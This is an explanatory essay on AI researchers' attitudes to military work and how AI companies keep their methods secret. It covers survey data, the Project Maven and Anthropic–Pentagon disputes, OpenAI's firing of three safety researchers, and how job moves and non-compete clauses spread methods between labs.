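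In CSET's survey, 38% of respondents felt positive about working on Pentagon-funded projects, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative. The most common attraction was interesting problems, followed by access to unusual resources. The most common drawback was discomfort with how the military might use their work. Respondents also often cited paperwork, security clearances and limits on publishing. But when asked what would make them more willing to do this work, fewer chose looser publishing rules than humanitarian projects or basic research. For this group at least, the purpose of the work seems to be a bigger obstacle than its secrecy.

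The machine-learning researchers were warier of the military. On a scale from 0 to 3, those working in the United States rated their trust in the US military to develop AI in the public interest at 0.73 on average, while the American public rated theirs at 1.56. Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who publish at academic conferences, and those who replied were more likely to work at universities than those who didn't. CSET looked for company employees on LinkedIn. The surveys' results probably differ partly because of who answered and partly because of the questions, since someone can be unwilling to build a weapon without objecting to a colleague who does.

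In *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, CSET compares its survey with one that the RAND Corporation carried out in 2021. Most of the 1,178 software engineers who replied to RAND were comfortable with a wide range of military uses, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. Only about 1% of the people RAND contacted replied, and CSET gives its own response rate as 4% in one publication and 1.4% in another. People with strong opinions may have been either more or less likely than others to answer.

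All three surveys predate ChatGPT, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the huge pay packages of 2025. No comparable survey of AI researchers seems to have appeared since. More recent polls have asked the public. For example, ARI, which campaigns for AI regulation, polled 2,200 American adults for *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026), but their answers can't show where AI researchers would agree to work.

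### What they did when it came to it

The best-known refusal, at Google, came before any of these surveys. In 2017 the company took an 18-month contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video programme. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a protest letter, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2019, 59% supported Google's decision and 9% opposed it.

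The protest changed Google's behaviour for years, but other companies continued the work on Maven. Microsoft employees also objected in 2018 to their company's bid for a large Pentagon cloud contract, but Microsoft went ahead and won it. A military customer that loses one supplier can usually find another, unless the lost supplier offers something nobody else can.

Google dropped its promise in February 2025. In April 2026 it signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking the chief executive to reconsider. According to Nolan, Alex Turner, a member of DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June after months of trying to change the company's mind. Others in London began campaigning for a union in May. Google refused to recognise the union voluntarily but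 offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. It did not withdraw from the Pentagon agreement.

In the 2019 survey, 31% of researchers said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind employs several thousand people, and far fewer than a third of them left in protest. The comparison isn't exact, because a contract for general use differs from a decision to build a weapon, and some employees may have threatened to resign in private. But people often overestimate in questionnaires how bravely they will act when they have a mortgage and unvested shares.

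In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the company itself refused to allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, though it had supplied the model for classified work. The Pentagon responded early in 2026 by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk and telling the military to stop using its products. OpenAI, xAI, Google and others accepted agreements for classified use.

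Anthropic sued, and the early rulings split. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate Pentagon designation, issued under another law, while it considered Anthropic's challenge. The Pentagon has already replaced Claude in most of its classified work.

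It is hard to say how much of Anthropic's refusal came from its researchers. Curi reports that the researchers complicated later efforts to reach a deal, which suggests that managers could not simply have given in. The Pentagon lost one of the best models but still had access to frontier AI. Anthropic still attracted people like Jumper after losing the Pentagon's business. Researchers' views on war may therefore affect which closed company they join, without leading them to join an open one.

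A state laboratory would find it harder to recruit researchers than a company with a military contract would. The US government's general pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year. Contractors and national laboratories can pay more, but almost certainly not hundreds of millions of dollars. A state laboratory would also have trouble hiring foreigners, who can't normally get a security clearance. About a fifth of those who gave their citizenship in CSET's survey weren't American.

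A secret programme would still need only a small share of the field. To hire 300 people from a pool of 10,000, it would need 3%, and the surveys suggest that far more than that would be willing. Refusals would be a serious problem if they came from the few researchers who could make the greatest difference. Neither survey shows whether those researchers would refuse, because both report averages for large groups, and the people with the most job offers may have quite different views.

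### What researchers can and can't change

Because researchers are scarce, they have power over policy inside the companies. Curi credits employees with helping to move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that the chief executives of AI companies had to take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep their best people.

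OpenAI says its positions follow from how quickly its technology is advancing, and Curi notes that companies had other reasons to change, such as growing public hostility to AI. The researchers mostly used their influence to ask for caution and outside oversight. None of the concessions Curi lists required a company to publish its methods, which would have been a much bigger sacrifice than changing its policy on a state bill.

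Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after an investigation into a suspected leak. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected them of passing information about its models' design to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. On 1 September, a news site had claimed that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning.

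OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information and that it didn't fire them for raising safety concerns. It had not approved the use of Signal, an encrypted messaging app, though it says this wasn't the only reason for firing them. The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never got a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sending it. Korbak says people throughout Silicon Valley regard disappearing messages as basic security. Wang says OpenAI told her it fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier and opened a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access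 itself. Greenblatt denies giving the news site anything confidential.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether anyone leaked a secret, but the case shows what OpenAI most wants to hide. Anthropic guards the same information. When it agreed to give METR's staff employee-like access to its systems, it excluded model architectures because of the risk of leaks.

The three fired researchers had been arguing for AI companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. If many researchers share that fear, OpenAI could lose people it wants to keep, although the firings are too recent to show any effect on recruitment. Firing people can also put secrets at risk, because they may take what they know to a new employer.

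### How a job move carries a method

A researcher who changes companies can usually help the new employer by knowing which of 20 plausible experiments is worth running, without taking any documents. Trade-secret law forbids employees to take code or disclose confidential methods, but they still remember what they learned, and their judgment can benefit a new employer even if they never reveal a secret.

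Some rough arithmetic shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 30 people know how to use a new method, in line with Aschenbrenner's guess of a few dozen, and each has a 10% chance of leaving for a rival in any year. The chance that all 30 are still there after six months is about

*0.9^(30 × 0.5) ≈ 0.21*

so there is a 79% chance that at least one has gone. The first departure comes after just under four months on average. If the rival then needs another four months to get the method working, the secret lasts about eight months. Halving the number of people who know it would roughly double the wait for the first departure, but fewer people would then be able to improve the method.

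The example assumes that whoever leaves passes the method on, which many people would refuse to do. It also treats the departures as independent, but researchers often leave in groups. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked on AlphaFold with Jumper, also went to Anthropic.

Meta's recruitment drive is probably the largest recent test of buying knowledge by hiring. After its Llama 4 model disappointed people in 2025, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other rivals at enormous cost. By August 2026, its best model ranked above Google's strongest released model on the Artificial Analysis index. Meta had fallen badly behind, but it recovered within about a year without its rivals publishing their methods. It also had plenty of chips, so the new staff don't account for all of the recovery.

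A non-compete clause, which forbids a departing employee to work for a rival for a set time, can slow the spread of a method through job moves. In the example, with a 12-month ban, a rival would get the method this way after about 20 months instead of about eight. But if rivals would have discovered the method themselves after ten months, the ban would give the owner only two extra months.

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, refuses to enforce non-compete clauses against ordinary employees. The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because engineers who changed jobs spread what they knew. Michigan accidentally repealed its ban on non-competes in 1985, and a 2009 study by Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found that inventors there then changed jobs about 8%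 less often than they otherwise would have. An 8% fall would make little difference to the example, since the first departure would still come after about four months. The wait that a non-compete imposes on those who do leave protects a secret for longer.

British courts enforce non-compete clauses that they consider reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using them to keep some staff in Britain from joining rivals for up to a year, on full pay. At their recent pace, the leading American laboratories would release about seven models in that time, and much of what the researcher knew would be out of date. The employer wants this, but it gives ambitious researchers a reason not to sign. A London company that relies on such clauses also has to compete for staff with Californian companies that can't impose them.

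Job moves spread methods less easily between the United States and China. Lambert told Shao that visa problems make it very hard for Chinese researchers even to visit the United States. Chinese law also permits non-competes of up to two years if the employer pays compensation. When a researcher leaves an American laboratory, the methods they know will therefore usually reach another American laboratory first, while Chinese developers depend more on published papers, the models themselves and their own research.
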